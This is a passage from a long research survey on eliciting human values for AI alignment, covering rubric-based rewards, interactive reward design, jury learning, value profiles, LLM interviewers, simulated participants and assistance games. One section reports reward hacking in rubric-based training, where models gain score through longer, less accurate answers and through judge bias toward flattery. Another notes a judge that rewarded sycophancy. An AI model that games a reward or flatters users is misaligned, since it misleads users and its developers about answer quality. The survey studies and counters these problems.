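They then divide the total by the highest score an answer could get. If 16 people give a criterion an average of +6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If one person gives another criterion +9, it contributes 9. In a rubric with only these two criteria, an answer that satisfies only the first scores 12/21, or 0.57, and one that satisfies only the second scores 9/21, or 0.43.

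Other rules would give very different results. The average rating alone would put the second criterion ahead by 9 to 6, while the sum of everyone's ratings would put the first ahead by 96 to 9. The fourth root is a compromise between following the person who cares most and counting how many people care, and the ratings can't show whether it is the right compromise. An average of zero can mean either indifference or strong disagreement, as can an even split in pairwise choices.

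The rule favours the ready-made criteria over the ones participants wrote. Participants did not see each other's criteria, so each criterion they wrote has only one rater and can contribute at most 10. A ready-made criterion with 16 raters contributes more than 10 if its average rating is above 5. A participant who thinks of a point everyone else missed therefore has less influence than the researchers who chose the ready-made list, even if the others would have agreed with her.

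### What the short version leaves out

The full rubrics often contain contradictions. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, another was to explain the Islamic context, and a third was to point out the drawbacks for women.

Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a second version, CoVal-core, in which language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four compatible ones per prompt, choosing those with the highest average ratings. The core rubric for the Senegal prompt requires a neutral tone, economic advantages with sources, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. It omits the Islamic context and conflicts with the request that the answer cover only economics. Someone who reads only the core rubric would not know that people had disagreed.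 The researchers acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants, and they published the full version alongside it.

The core version also weights every criterion equally. When a user asked for help forging documents to adopt a child from Guatemala, a GPT-5 chat model refused but met only two of the four criteria, because it didn't explain the legal penalties clearly enough or recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. An answer that did both and then explained how to forge the documents would also score two out of four. Like the essential features of the learning tool, the ban on forgery instructions would work better as a constraint than as one point among several.

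### How well the criteria predict choices

To validate the rubrics, the researchers recruited 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original survey. Each person ranked three answers to each of up to 20 prompts, drawn from a set of 140. One was the top answer from the original survey. A language model wrote the other two by revising that answer, once with the rubric and once with only general instructions to improve it.

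Participants preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched about 75% of the pairs in the crowd's combined ranking. Individuals are harder to predict because they disagree with each other. If 65% of people prefer one answer, a single score can match at most 65% of their choices.

On the four answers from the original survey, the full rubrics agreed with the crowd only 61% of the time, and the core ones 58%. This is surprising, because those answers differed more in their scores, and larger differences generally made people's choices easier to predict. Hitzig and colleagues say that the two sets of answers are hard to compare. One possible explanation is that revised answers tend to contain more material, which would help them satisfy more criteria, while people may have preferred them for other reasons, such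 as clearer writing.

The researchers used CoVal as a measuring tool to compare five versions of GPT-5 and did not train a model on it. The versions that reason before answering scored higher than the chat versions, and the scores showed which criteria made the difference. Unlike an ordinary reward model, CoVal lets a reader identify a criterion she thinks is wrong, remove it, and check whether the order of the models changes.

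### Talking before judging

CoVal combines the views of a crowd, but a similar approach can produce a reward model for one person. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built a chat system that helps people work out what they mean by a value before it tries to learn from them. They call the method Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment.

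Their main example is a simple game in which four characters each own an orchard. One of them, controlled by an AI agent, earns a reward for picking apples, and the user has to teach it to behave respectfully. The process has four steps:

1. The system sorts more than 1,000 recorded episodes into groups of similar behaviour and shows the user a typical one from each group. The user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful.
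2. A language model guesses what the user's judgements depend on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests things the user may not have considered, such as whether the agent picks up rubbish. The user responds and can revise the earlier judgements.
3. The system looks for the episode it is least sure about and asks the user to explain that one too. If it puts the probabilities of "respectful" and "disrespectful" at 0.55 and 0.45, it is much less sure than at 0.99 and 0.01.
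4. A language model reads the whole conversation and judges new episodes on the user's behalf, giving a reward of 1 for respectful behaviour and 0 otherwise.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is a shorter account by the same researchers of the same two studies, which involved 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by respect, which took about 16 minutes on average. Between them, they used 12 features of the agent's behaviour to decide, and only one pair relied on the same set. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone.

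| Accuracy in predicting a person's judgements | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Similar system without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's judgements | 59% | 79% |
| One small network trained on everyone's judgements | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score 50% on the respect task, and pooling everyone's judgements was useless there because people meant different things by "respect". People agreed more on the car dilemmas, and a simple network trained on 30 judgements did much better than the conversation. A personal conversation therefore seems most useful when people disagree and there is little data on each of them. The language models used are now several generations old, so newer ones might do better on both tasks.

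The gain from reflection is less certain than it appears in the table, because the system without reflection also had less information: it lacked the user's replies to the language model's guesses. Some participants said the suggestions had changed their definition of respect. The system may have helped them notice something they already cared about, or given them an idea they would not otherwise have had. The ready-made criteria in CoVal raise the same question. Researchers could test this by giving different people different suggestions and checking whether their definitions still differ a week later.

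Even the better system was wrong about a person's idea of respect roughly a third of the time. The studies tested its predictions but did not train an agent to act on them. A harder test would be to train an agent for each participant and see whether participants could recognise their own.

### Choosing a jury

Individual models also let whoever deploys a system decide openly whose judgement counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) uses them to classify content on which people often disagree, such as toxic comments. A model learns to predict how each annotator would judge a new comment, whereas ordinary training follows the majority of annotators. The deployer then decides how many seats on a jury go to annotators of each kind. The software draws many juries with this composition, averages the predicted judgements within each one and takes the median of these averages.

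Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a group that a comment insults. If 90% of them and 30% of everyone else consider it toxic, only 36% of all annotators do, so the comment stays up. On a jury where the group has half the seats, the figure is 60%, and the comment comes down.

VentureBeat's *Stanford researchers propose jury learning as a way to mitigate bias* reports that 18 moderators of online communities put together juries with almost three times as many non-white members and roughly 32 times as many non-binary members as the group that annotated a large public dataset. The moderators evidently wanted different people to decide. But the people whose comments they moderate did not choose the juries. The jurors also don't see the comment or talk to each other, so no juror can persuade the others.

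### A reward with weights that people can change

By autumn 2026, researchers were using readable criteria to change how language models behave. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues had a Claude model turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, and refined the list over several rounds. They used 89 of the criteria, since the others rarely came up in their experiments. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores on the criteria, like the formula for the car journey but with many more terms. To set the weights, they had a language model rank answers according to the constitution, then found the weights that best reproduced its rankings.

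Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. But when Google's Gemma 3 ranked the answers, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so training would have encouraged it. In an ordinary reward model, this tendency would have stayed hidden unless somebody thought to test for it. Here the researchers could see the weight and change it to a penalty. After training with the penalty, the model's rating of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it, including for kinds of text it had not seen in training.

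A single answer often can't show whether a model is being sycophantic, because the model might have given the same answer without the user's opinion in the prompt. The researchers therefore removed the opinion, generated new answers and checked whether the verdict changed. A workshop participant could suggest a test like this without knowing how to program it.

In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues deliberately added gender stereotypes to the preference data for a model that recommends jobs. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained model. The rubric-based reward mostly did not, because its criteria covered unequal treatment in general but could not express which gender should benefit. For the same reason, a reward built this way, like the formula for the car journey, will struggle to learn about anything its criteria leave out, such as street lighting.

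The criteria came from a company's document, and AI models wrote and scored them. The same method could instead start from criteria written by the public, and people could then argue about a particular weight. In the experiments, the researchers chose the best answers from a fixed collection and trained models to imitate them, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit the reward than reinforcement learning does.

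### Value profiles

Another way to personalise a model is to give people a standard questionnaire. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses one with 57 questions to measure how much a person cares about each of 19 values, relative to that person's average. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include tradition, achievement and personal security. The researchers selected 152 contrasting profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and tested them on invented requests for advice that put values in conflict.

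For each request, a language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value and picks the two values with the highest results. Suppose a woman asks how to get home late at night, and her scores are 2.0 for tradition, 1.5 for independence and 1.0 for personal security. If security has a relevance of 1, independence 0.5 and tradition 0, the results are 1.0, 0.75 and 0. The system then instructs the chatbot to consider security and independence, and leaves out tradition even though it is her highest-scoring value.

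An AI judge then rated which values each answer expressed. The rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own priorities was 0.13 for a small Llama model with no information about the user, and it stayed at 0.13 when the model was given the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. It rose to 0.29 with the full profile and 0.37 with only the values selected for the request. Extra training for each value brought it to 0.52, though the judge then rated the reasoning in the answers lower. The demographic result supports the view that age or ethnicity is a poor substitute for asking people what they value.

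Human readers noticed a much smaller difference. When 51 people rated how strongly the answers expressed the selected values, the average was 4.44 out of 6 for the ordinary model and 4.62 for the one given the values to consider. The study did not measure whether the advice helped anyone. Answers matched users' priorities least well for users who cared most about power or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' cautious, prosocial tendencies cause this mismatch. They also warn that a value profile is sensitive information and that a company could use it to write more persuasive messages.

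A profile is less specific than the reasons people give in conversation. The woman who is afraid of the dark and the man whose knee hurts could both score 1.0 on personal security, and the system would then treat them alike. The system decides which values are relevant to each request, but it does so in the same way for everyone.

### Satisfying the rubric without improving the answer

People can read a rubric and object to it, but a model trained on it can learn to satisfy it in ways nobody intended. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In the medical run with the better of two training judges, a panel of three strong AI models used the rubrics to compare answers from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's on 85.8%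 of prompts. When the comparison did not use the rubrics, the original model's answers won on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the rubrics was partly responsible. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria about being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. In the CoVal examples, three of the four core criteria on universal basic income also require the model to include something, and an answer would have to be excessively long to get a full score on the longer rubric. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training on the scores could produce answers that read like checklists.

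The judge that applies the rubric can also make mistakes. With a weak judge, 65% of the new credit the model earned on medical tasks late in training was for criteria that all three stronger judges said it had not met. Often a criterion had two parts and the answer satisfied only one. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus random error and bias, which can favour long answers, flattery or self-praise. A model can therefore raise its score without meeting any more criteria.

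*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model never has a fixed list to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts. Developers can also ask people to compare some of the trained model's answers with the older model's, without showing them the rubric. If people prefer the older model, the rubric is missing something, and the developers can ask them what it is. That would bring participants back when their criteria are most likely to fail.

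### Using criteria in new situations

Each of CoVal's criteria was written for one of its 986 prompts, and users will ask about far more than those prompts cover. A criterion about the economics of polygyny doesn't help in judging answers to a question about adoption. The validation study tested new answers and included new people, but it used prompts from the original set, so it doesn't show whether criteria written for one question would predict what people want from answers to another. The reward models from the orchard game have a similar limit, since a person's views on stealing apples are of little use in predicting what they would consider respectful behaviour in a hospital.

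Broader criteria generalize better. In the experiments by Gaebler and colleagues, changing the weight on political arguments had a similar effect on topics the model had not seen in training. But a broad criterion requires more interpretation from the judge. For example, "recommend a lit route" is easy to check but doesn't help in daylight, while "consider what would make this person feel safe" applies at any hour, but the judge has to work out what that is.

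A developer could store each broad criterion with the specific cases that led to it and the reasons people gave. When a new question comes up, a language model could use the closest cases to draft a rubric, and some of the original participants could correct it. CoVal-full would be a reasonable place to start, because it keeps the criteria that the shorter version drops. The developer would have to test the drafts on prompts not used to write them, and check separately how well they predict the choices of people with minority views.

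## Using language models to interview, interpret and stand in for people

Contextual research is slow because researchers have to observe or interview people and then make sense of their notes. Language models could help such methods reach as many people as reward modelling does by interviewing far more people, analysing the transcripts, or answering for people nobody has interviewed. Interviews and analysis start from something a person said, but a simulated participant's answers may not, and there may be nobody to object when those answers are wrong.

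### Models that ask the questions

Someone who says she likes articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or want to improve her serve. A written instruction leaves this open, but a language model can ask her which she means. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 388 people. GPT-4 questioned some participants for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

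Asking questions worked better than knowing nothing about the person in all three areas, though for email addresses only one style of questioning made a significant difference. It also worked better than using the person's own paragraph in most comparisons, but not clearly on the moral question. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but then accepted one ending in ".edu". People may not know the rules they apply until they see a case, like the secretary who misdescribed how she checked her messages.

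Later systems conduct whole interviews. *LLMREI* (2025) asks people what they need from a new piece of software. It fully drew out up to 61% of the requirements written into its test scenarios and partly drew out another 13%. For *AInterviewer* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to chat with an AI model or a trained human interviewer. The AI interviews produced more text overall because the model wrote its questions much faster, but the researchers do not think it can replace an expert. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, finds it unclear how good their follow-up questions are and calls for research on whether they can build rapport.

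Language models can interview very large numbers of people. In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. At the planned 10 to 15 minutes each, one interviewer would have needed about seven to ten years of full-time work. Many people began by talking about productivity, but some gave a different answer when Claude asked what that would make possible. One person who wanted to automate emails turned out to want more time with family. The designer of a reward function also asks "why" to get from means to ends.

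The study included only people who already used Claude, and it relied on what they said about themselves. In an earlier trial with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) found that 65% described AI's main role as working with them rather than doing tasks for them. In its data on actual Claude conversations, only 47% of tasks involved working together in this way. The two samples differ, so this doesn't prove that people misdescribed their habits. But a chatbot that interviews someone for 15 minutes can't watch her work and point out where it differs from her description.

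*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tests whether a model can learn from an interview what someone would do. A model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten main questions and a few follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then chose what to do in 25 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

| Basis for the prediction | Score |
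|---|---|
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The sample is small, but large enough to make a gain of more than about three percentage points unlikely. A more capable predictor would probably not help much, because for 85% of the errors on multiple-choice questions, another AI model found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. People had described their values, fears and ways of coping, but such descriptions rarely show what someone would choose in a particular case. For example, someone can say loyalty matters to her without revealing whether she would report a friend who cheats.

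This may be why Li and colleagues had more success. Their model asked about stealing bread and then predicted judgements about stealing bread. The dialogue system that learned what people meant by respect also asked about the behaviour it would later judge. Su and colleagues recommend asking about short scenarios that resemble the decision, and about what people have done rather than their ideals. They had already tried four fixed questions roughly like these, which worked no better than the model's own follow-ups, so the remedy remains unproven.

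### Models that read the transcripts

Someone also has to decide what an interview shows about a person's values. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models with six experts, including anthropologists and economists, using 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and families. Each expert picked out the most prominent values, and the researchers sorted these into Schwartz's ten broad types. A majority vote then produced a top three for each interview.

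The experts often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.389. The researchers therefore also measured how well each expert matched the combined judgement of the others, to show what they could reasonably expect of a model.

| | Overlap with the top three | Overlap, with more weight on the top ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 58.2 | 52.0 |
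| Qwen3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8-billion-parameter version) | 24.9 | 17.9 |

When both lists contain three values, the first column is the percentage of values they share. Qwen3 matched about 1.7 of the three values, almost the same number as an expert, but was much worse at ranking them. Picking three of the ten types at random would give a score of 30, so the smallest model did worse than guessing. The study used models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

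All four models identified security as a value in the interviews more often than the experts did. A travel assistant that used these models to profile its users from interviews would recommend the safest route to some people who care more about their independence. Voting among the models would not help, because they all have the same tendency. In the tests, combining three models raised the first score by about 9.5 points over the average single model, but only to about the level of Qwen3 alone. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts overlooked. Asking the interviewees would help to settle whether they did.

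In a larger study, *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026) analysed 167 interviews about diabetes care at 12 American community health centres, some 1.3 million words in all. Like Arzberger and colleagues, they reported no agreement coefficient. Instead, they compared analyses done with and without a model on a small part of the data, and accepted the model's help if the results differed about as much as two researchers' would. This suits their aims, but they judged the results themselves, when they had a deadline and stood to save a great deal of time by using the model.

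In one task, using a model to sort short summaries from the health centres into themes cut the time one researcher needed by 30% and another by 55%. For the transcripts, the researchers estimated from a manual trial that one person would need nearly two years to code everything, but they had nine months.

The model, GPT-4o, reported what the health centres did well more readily than what went wrong, so the researchers paired each question with another about barriers. It also stuck too closely to any examples in a question, so they asked the question again without them. They required a quotation for every claim and used a script to check that the words appeared in the transcript. Even then, the model sometimes treated one person's remark as true of the whole health centre. This was partly because it was given only excerpts, since the interviews from many of the centres were too long for it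 to process at once. Newer models can process much more text at once.

The researchers ended up using the model's output mainly to find relevant quotations, and then went back to the transcripts. The interviews confirmed that all 12 centres struggled to keep staff, so the researchers added measures for employees' wellbeing to a programme that had none.

A tendency to report good news is a serious fault in alignment work because complaints like P7's are often the most useful data. Models can also miss what people only imply, as when OpenAI's automated route missed the sign of suicidal intent that a researcher noticed. But they can also find themes that people overlook. In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*, Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues (2025) had three models analyse life-story interviews with 24 hospital patients. Of the 12 themes in an earlier human analysis,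 Claude found seven, Gemini five and GPT-4o none. Each model also found one theme, such as a longing for normality, that the original researchers had missed but judged insightful.

Four experts then rated the analyses out of 5. The human analysis averaged 4.56 and Gemini's 4.21, not a significant difference, although they shared fewer than half their themes. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that an analysis is bad, and a model may be most useful for providing a second, different reading. The human analysis was three times as long as Gemini's, and longer analyses tended to score higher. The patients didn't rate the analyses, and they might have recognised themselves in only one of them.

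### Models that answer for people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulation of each of 1,052 Americans from a two-hour interview. The simulations then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, which the real people answered twice, two weeks apart. The main result was a normalised accuracy of 85%, where

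normalised accuracy = share of answers the simulation matches / share of answers the person repeats

If a woman gives the same answer to 80% of the questions when asked again two weeks later, and her simulation matches 68% of her answers, its normalised accuracy is 0.68/0.80, or 85%. This adjustment is fair, since no simulation should have to be more consistent than the person, but the figure is easy to misread as the share of answers that were right. Results also varied a lot by question. The simulations matched 70% of people's answers on government spending on health (91% normalised) but 33% on space exploration (45% normalised), where guessing among the three answers would have done about as well.

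A high score also doesn't require much knowledge of the individual. Suppose 60% of people choose the most common answer to a question, and people repeat their own answers 80% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would then score 75% (60/80). *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that simulations given only people's demographic details scored about 70%, so the interview improved predictions of survey opinions by roughly 15 points. Su and colleagues found no such gain for decisions.

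Some simulations use no interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions from surveys like those in its training data, about 4.5% of a group's estimated answers would have had to change to match the real ones, compared with 5.6% if every group were assumed to answer like its country as a whole. A bus company could use such estimates to judge how many people might want a later service, but not to find out why they want it.

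*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) goes beyond survey answers by having simulated adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. The danger is that these simulated adults will express the model's idea of such people instead of what real people think. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found in 2025 that language models misportray identity groups and make their members seem more alike than they are. If a developer asks a model to play 50 wheelchair users, nearly all of them may ask for a route without steps. A real group might include someone who avoids a certain station because the staff insist on pushing her chair. Su and colleagues cite another study in which simulated copies of individuals varied too little, even when the model had detailed information about each person.

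Flattening has little effect on estimates of what most people want. It matters much more when developers are looking for needs they have not thought of, because the people with those needs often differ from the rest of their group.

### Rewards from simulated stakeholders

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) simulates the design process as well as the people. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. Together they list the objectives people might have, drop those the system cannot measure, and write the rest as code. For pandemic lockdown rules, the list might include the share of people who are critically ill and how strict the rules are.

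The system then invents pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two of these features. One question might ask people to compare a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases to looser rules with more critical cases. The answers determine the weights, as in Shi and Knox's questions about car journeys. Because the outcomes are invented, nobody has to impose a bad lockdown or give patients the wrong dose of insulin to produce examples for people to judge.

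In most tests, the simulated process did better than asking a model to write the reward function directly from the same description of the goals. In an insulin task that gave priority to avoiding health risks, it reached a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.85 with the true reward, compared with 0.27 for the direct method. It did worse in one test on motorway traffic.

In these tests, Gemini 3 played the stakeholder and the facilitator, and also judged the pairs. A language model had also written the description of the goals from a summary of the true reward, which was a formula from an existing benchmark. The experiment therefore shows that the process can recover a formula from a description of it, but not whether a simulated patient would think of what matters to real patients. Someone with diabetes may hate injecting herself at work, for instance. Even if the simulated patient mentioned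 this, the facilitator would probably drop it, because the system records little beyond glucose readings and insulin doses.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a follow-up study with human stakeholders to find out whether people can make sense of imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. Real patients could also correct the list of objectives before anyone sets the weights. That would take them perhaps an hour, whereas judging the 1,000 pairs used in one version of the tests would take over eight hours at 30 seconds per pair.

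### When a guess becomes training data

Simulated answers are riskiest when developers train on them, because the next model then learns from a model's guess about a group. Suppose 60% of night-shift nurses prefer to take the bus home and 40% prefer to walk, but a model simulating them picks the bus 90% of the time. A reward model fitted to the nurses' own choices would score the bus 0.41 higher than walking, while one fitted to the simulated choices would score it 2.2 higher.

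With a KL penalty of strength 1, a policy that starts out recommending the two equally often ends up recommending the bus 60% of the time in one case and 90% in the other. If developers then use the new model to simulate nurses, it may exaggerate the nurses' preference for the bus even more. Collecting a million simulated answers instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, because no nurse has contributed to it. The simulation studies described above each cover only one step of this cycle, so they don't show how quickly errors would build up.

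A weaker version of the cycle can occur with real interviews. In the study of 80,508 users, Claude asked the questions, sorted the answers into categories and picked out representative quotations. Anthropic says the findings help shape how it builds Claude. Real people supplied the answers and researchers took part in the analysis, so the process does include information from outside Claude. But if Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of complaint, the findings will understate it, and the next version of Claude may overlook it too.

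### Letting people correct the result

A model extends what people said if someone can trace each conclusion to a person who could have it changed. It replaces those people if nobody can say "that isn't what I meant". By this standard, the health researchers' quotations were an extension. Park and colleagues' simulations fall in between, since each one starts from a real interview but answers questions the person has never heard. The simulated diabetes patient is a replacement, which might still be useful for trying out questions before a study but can't meet an obligation to give patients a say.

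Developers can check a simulation by asking real members of the group some of the same questions. They should compare the spread of answers as well as the averages, since a simulation can get the average right while understating how much people differ. They should also check whether it is more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone, a comparison that revealed the weakness of the one-hour interviews.

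Whoever checks an interpretation should not know which answer is supposed to be right. When Su and colleagues had an AI model search the transcripts without seeing the answers or the predictions, the predictions were about as accurate where it found relevant evidence (43%) as where it didn't (41%). In an earlier search with the correct answers in view, the model had found relevant evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions and only 15% of the wrong ones, which seemed to show that evidence made predictions more accurate.

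The most direct way to check an interpretation is to show it to the person it concerns, as in contextual inquiry. In Anthropic's trial with professionals, 97% of participants rated how well the conversation captured their thoughts at 5 or higher out of 7, but they did not rate the themes that the analysis later drew from it. Anthropic also says it may email participants its published findings, which would inform them without asking whether it had understood them.

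A model that can interview 80,000 people can also show each of them a one-sentence summary of what they want, with an example of how a chatbot following it would behave, and ask for corrections. Some people will agree with anything that sounds plausible. To find out how many, researchers could give a small group summaries that each contain one deliberate mistake, and tell them about it afterwards. If half of that group don't object, everyone else's approval is weak evidence that their summaries are right.

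## Correcting a system during use, and the errors users cannot see

Someone can approve a one-sentence summary of what she wants, then hurt her knee a month later and find that her usual route home no longer suits her. No interview before the model's release could have revealed this, so both approaches need a way for people to correct a system while they use it. Researchers on the formal side have developed *assistance games*, in which the system starts out unsure what a person wants and learns from what the person does. Participatory design researchers have looked for ways to let people correct a system, dispute its rules or refuse to use it.

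### When an assistant should ask

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the reward for one step as

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the current state of the environment, a_H is what the person does, a_R is what the assistant does, and θ is the person's goal. The assistant cannot observe θ, so it has to choose its actions from s and the record of what both of them have done so far. The best assistant is the one whose policy, paired with the way the person behaves, gives the highest expected total reward.

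In RLHF, annotators usually compare single answers, which discourages a model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, asking can lead to a better expected result. Suppose the travel assistant can send a woman home by bus or on foot. The right choice is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, and asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts her. If the assistant estimates a 70% chance that she wants the bus, choosing the bus immediately is worth 7 on average and asking first is worth 9. At 95%, choosing the bus immediately is worth 9.5, so the assistant should not ask.

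The answer changes if a mistake is more serious. Suppose the wrong route would frighten her badly enough to count as −40. Choosing the bus when 95% sure is then worth only 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5, so the assistant should ask. It would have to be more than 98% sure to go ahead without asking.

A correction also provides information. If she cancels the bus, the assistant lowers its estimate of how likely she was to want it, and can use the new estimate the next night.

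### Helping people build houses

Most earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues used a building game based on Minecraft, in which the player sees a transparent blueprint of a house and the assistant does not. They estimate that the game has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

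A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about the unknown house were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which blocks the house contains and what the player will do next. During training, a search method adapted from a program that plays chess and Go uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions.

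The researchers tested the result with a simulated player on 1,000 rounds of building:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall. When the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

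The researchers did not compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, partly because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge. The experiment shows that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but not that they work better than RLHF, the method most developers use.

### When the assistant misreads people

An assistant can learn from someone's behaviour only if it has a model of how people with different goals behave. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two assumed that people act almost optimally. These predicted real players' actions badly and built houses much faster than the players did. For their main tests, the researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of real players, using 18 recorded sessions by five people.

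That was enough for Minecraft, where a player who breaks a block probably wants it gone. What people say is harder to interpret. Suppose the travel assistant starts with a 50% chance that the woman is afraid of the unlit road, and asks whether she would like to avoid it. She replies, "I don't mind." In the assistant's model, 5% of frightened people would say this, as would 95% of everyone else, so it lowers the chance that she is afraid to 5% and sends her on foot. But if 60% of frightened people say they don't mind, because they would rather not make a fuss, the true chance is 39%. Asking again could make the error worse, because a second "I don't mind" would lower the assistant's estimate further.

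Contextual research could help here. An interviewer who knows that "could be" usually means no has a better model of people than one who takes the words literally. Developers could test whether giving an assistant such knowledge improves its predictions.

The list of possible goals can also be too narrow. In the Minecraft game, every goal is an arrangement of blocks, so a player who wanted to build the roof himself could not teach the assistant this. If street lighting isn't part of any θ the travel assistant considers, it will have to attribute the woman's corrections to something else, perhaps a dislike of walking.

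Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. This would give the chatbot an incentive to ask questions and less incentive to fool the user, since its reward would depend on the judge. But the user in training would be simulated, with the risks that involves, and the judge could still make mistakes. In Minecraft, the researchers could calculate the true reward from the blueprint, but there is no equivalent for what a person wants from a conversation.

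### Correcting, contesting and refusing

An assistance game treats a correction as evidence about one person's goal. People may also want to challenge the system itself. In the diary study of researchers who used language models, some participants thought that not using one should be an option.

The woman going home at night *corrects* the assistant when she changes the route, *contests* it when she disputes its rule that any road with a pavement is safe, and *refuses* it when she turns it off. A correction is useful only if the assistant adapts to it. To contest the rule, she needs someone at the company who has the authority to change it and is required to reply. Refusing is a real choice only if she has another way to find out when the bus leaves. The assistance game covers correction, and she can refuse the assistant's advice by ignoring it. But no move in the game lets her contest the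 designers' choice of which goals to count as possible.

Much of the research on interfaces for alignment helps people give feedback for training rather than correct a system during use. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six such interfaces and argues that researchers too often treat interface design as a detail. One of them, DxHF, uses a language model to break two answers into claims and draws lines between corresponding claims. This can help an annotator find a difference between two long answers, but her feedback is still a choice between them. Shi suggests that future interfaces could also accept corrections, demonstrations and descriptions.

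A user who contests a rule has a stronger case if she can show that it has failed other people too. Suppose the assistant sends people down an unlit road on 1 in 1,000 night journeys. Someone who makes 100 such journeys a year has about a 10% chance of being sent down one, and may think it was bad luck if it happens. Among 2,000 such people, it will happen about 200 times a year. Even if only one in ten cases is reported, the 20 reports may show that most cases come from a district where the map is out of date.

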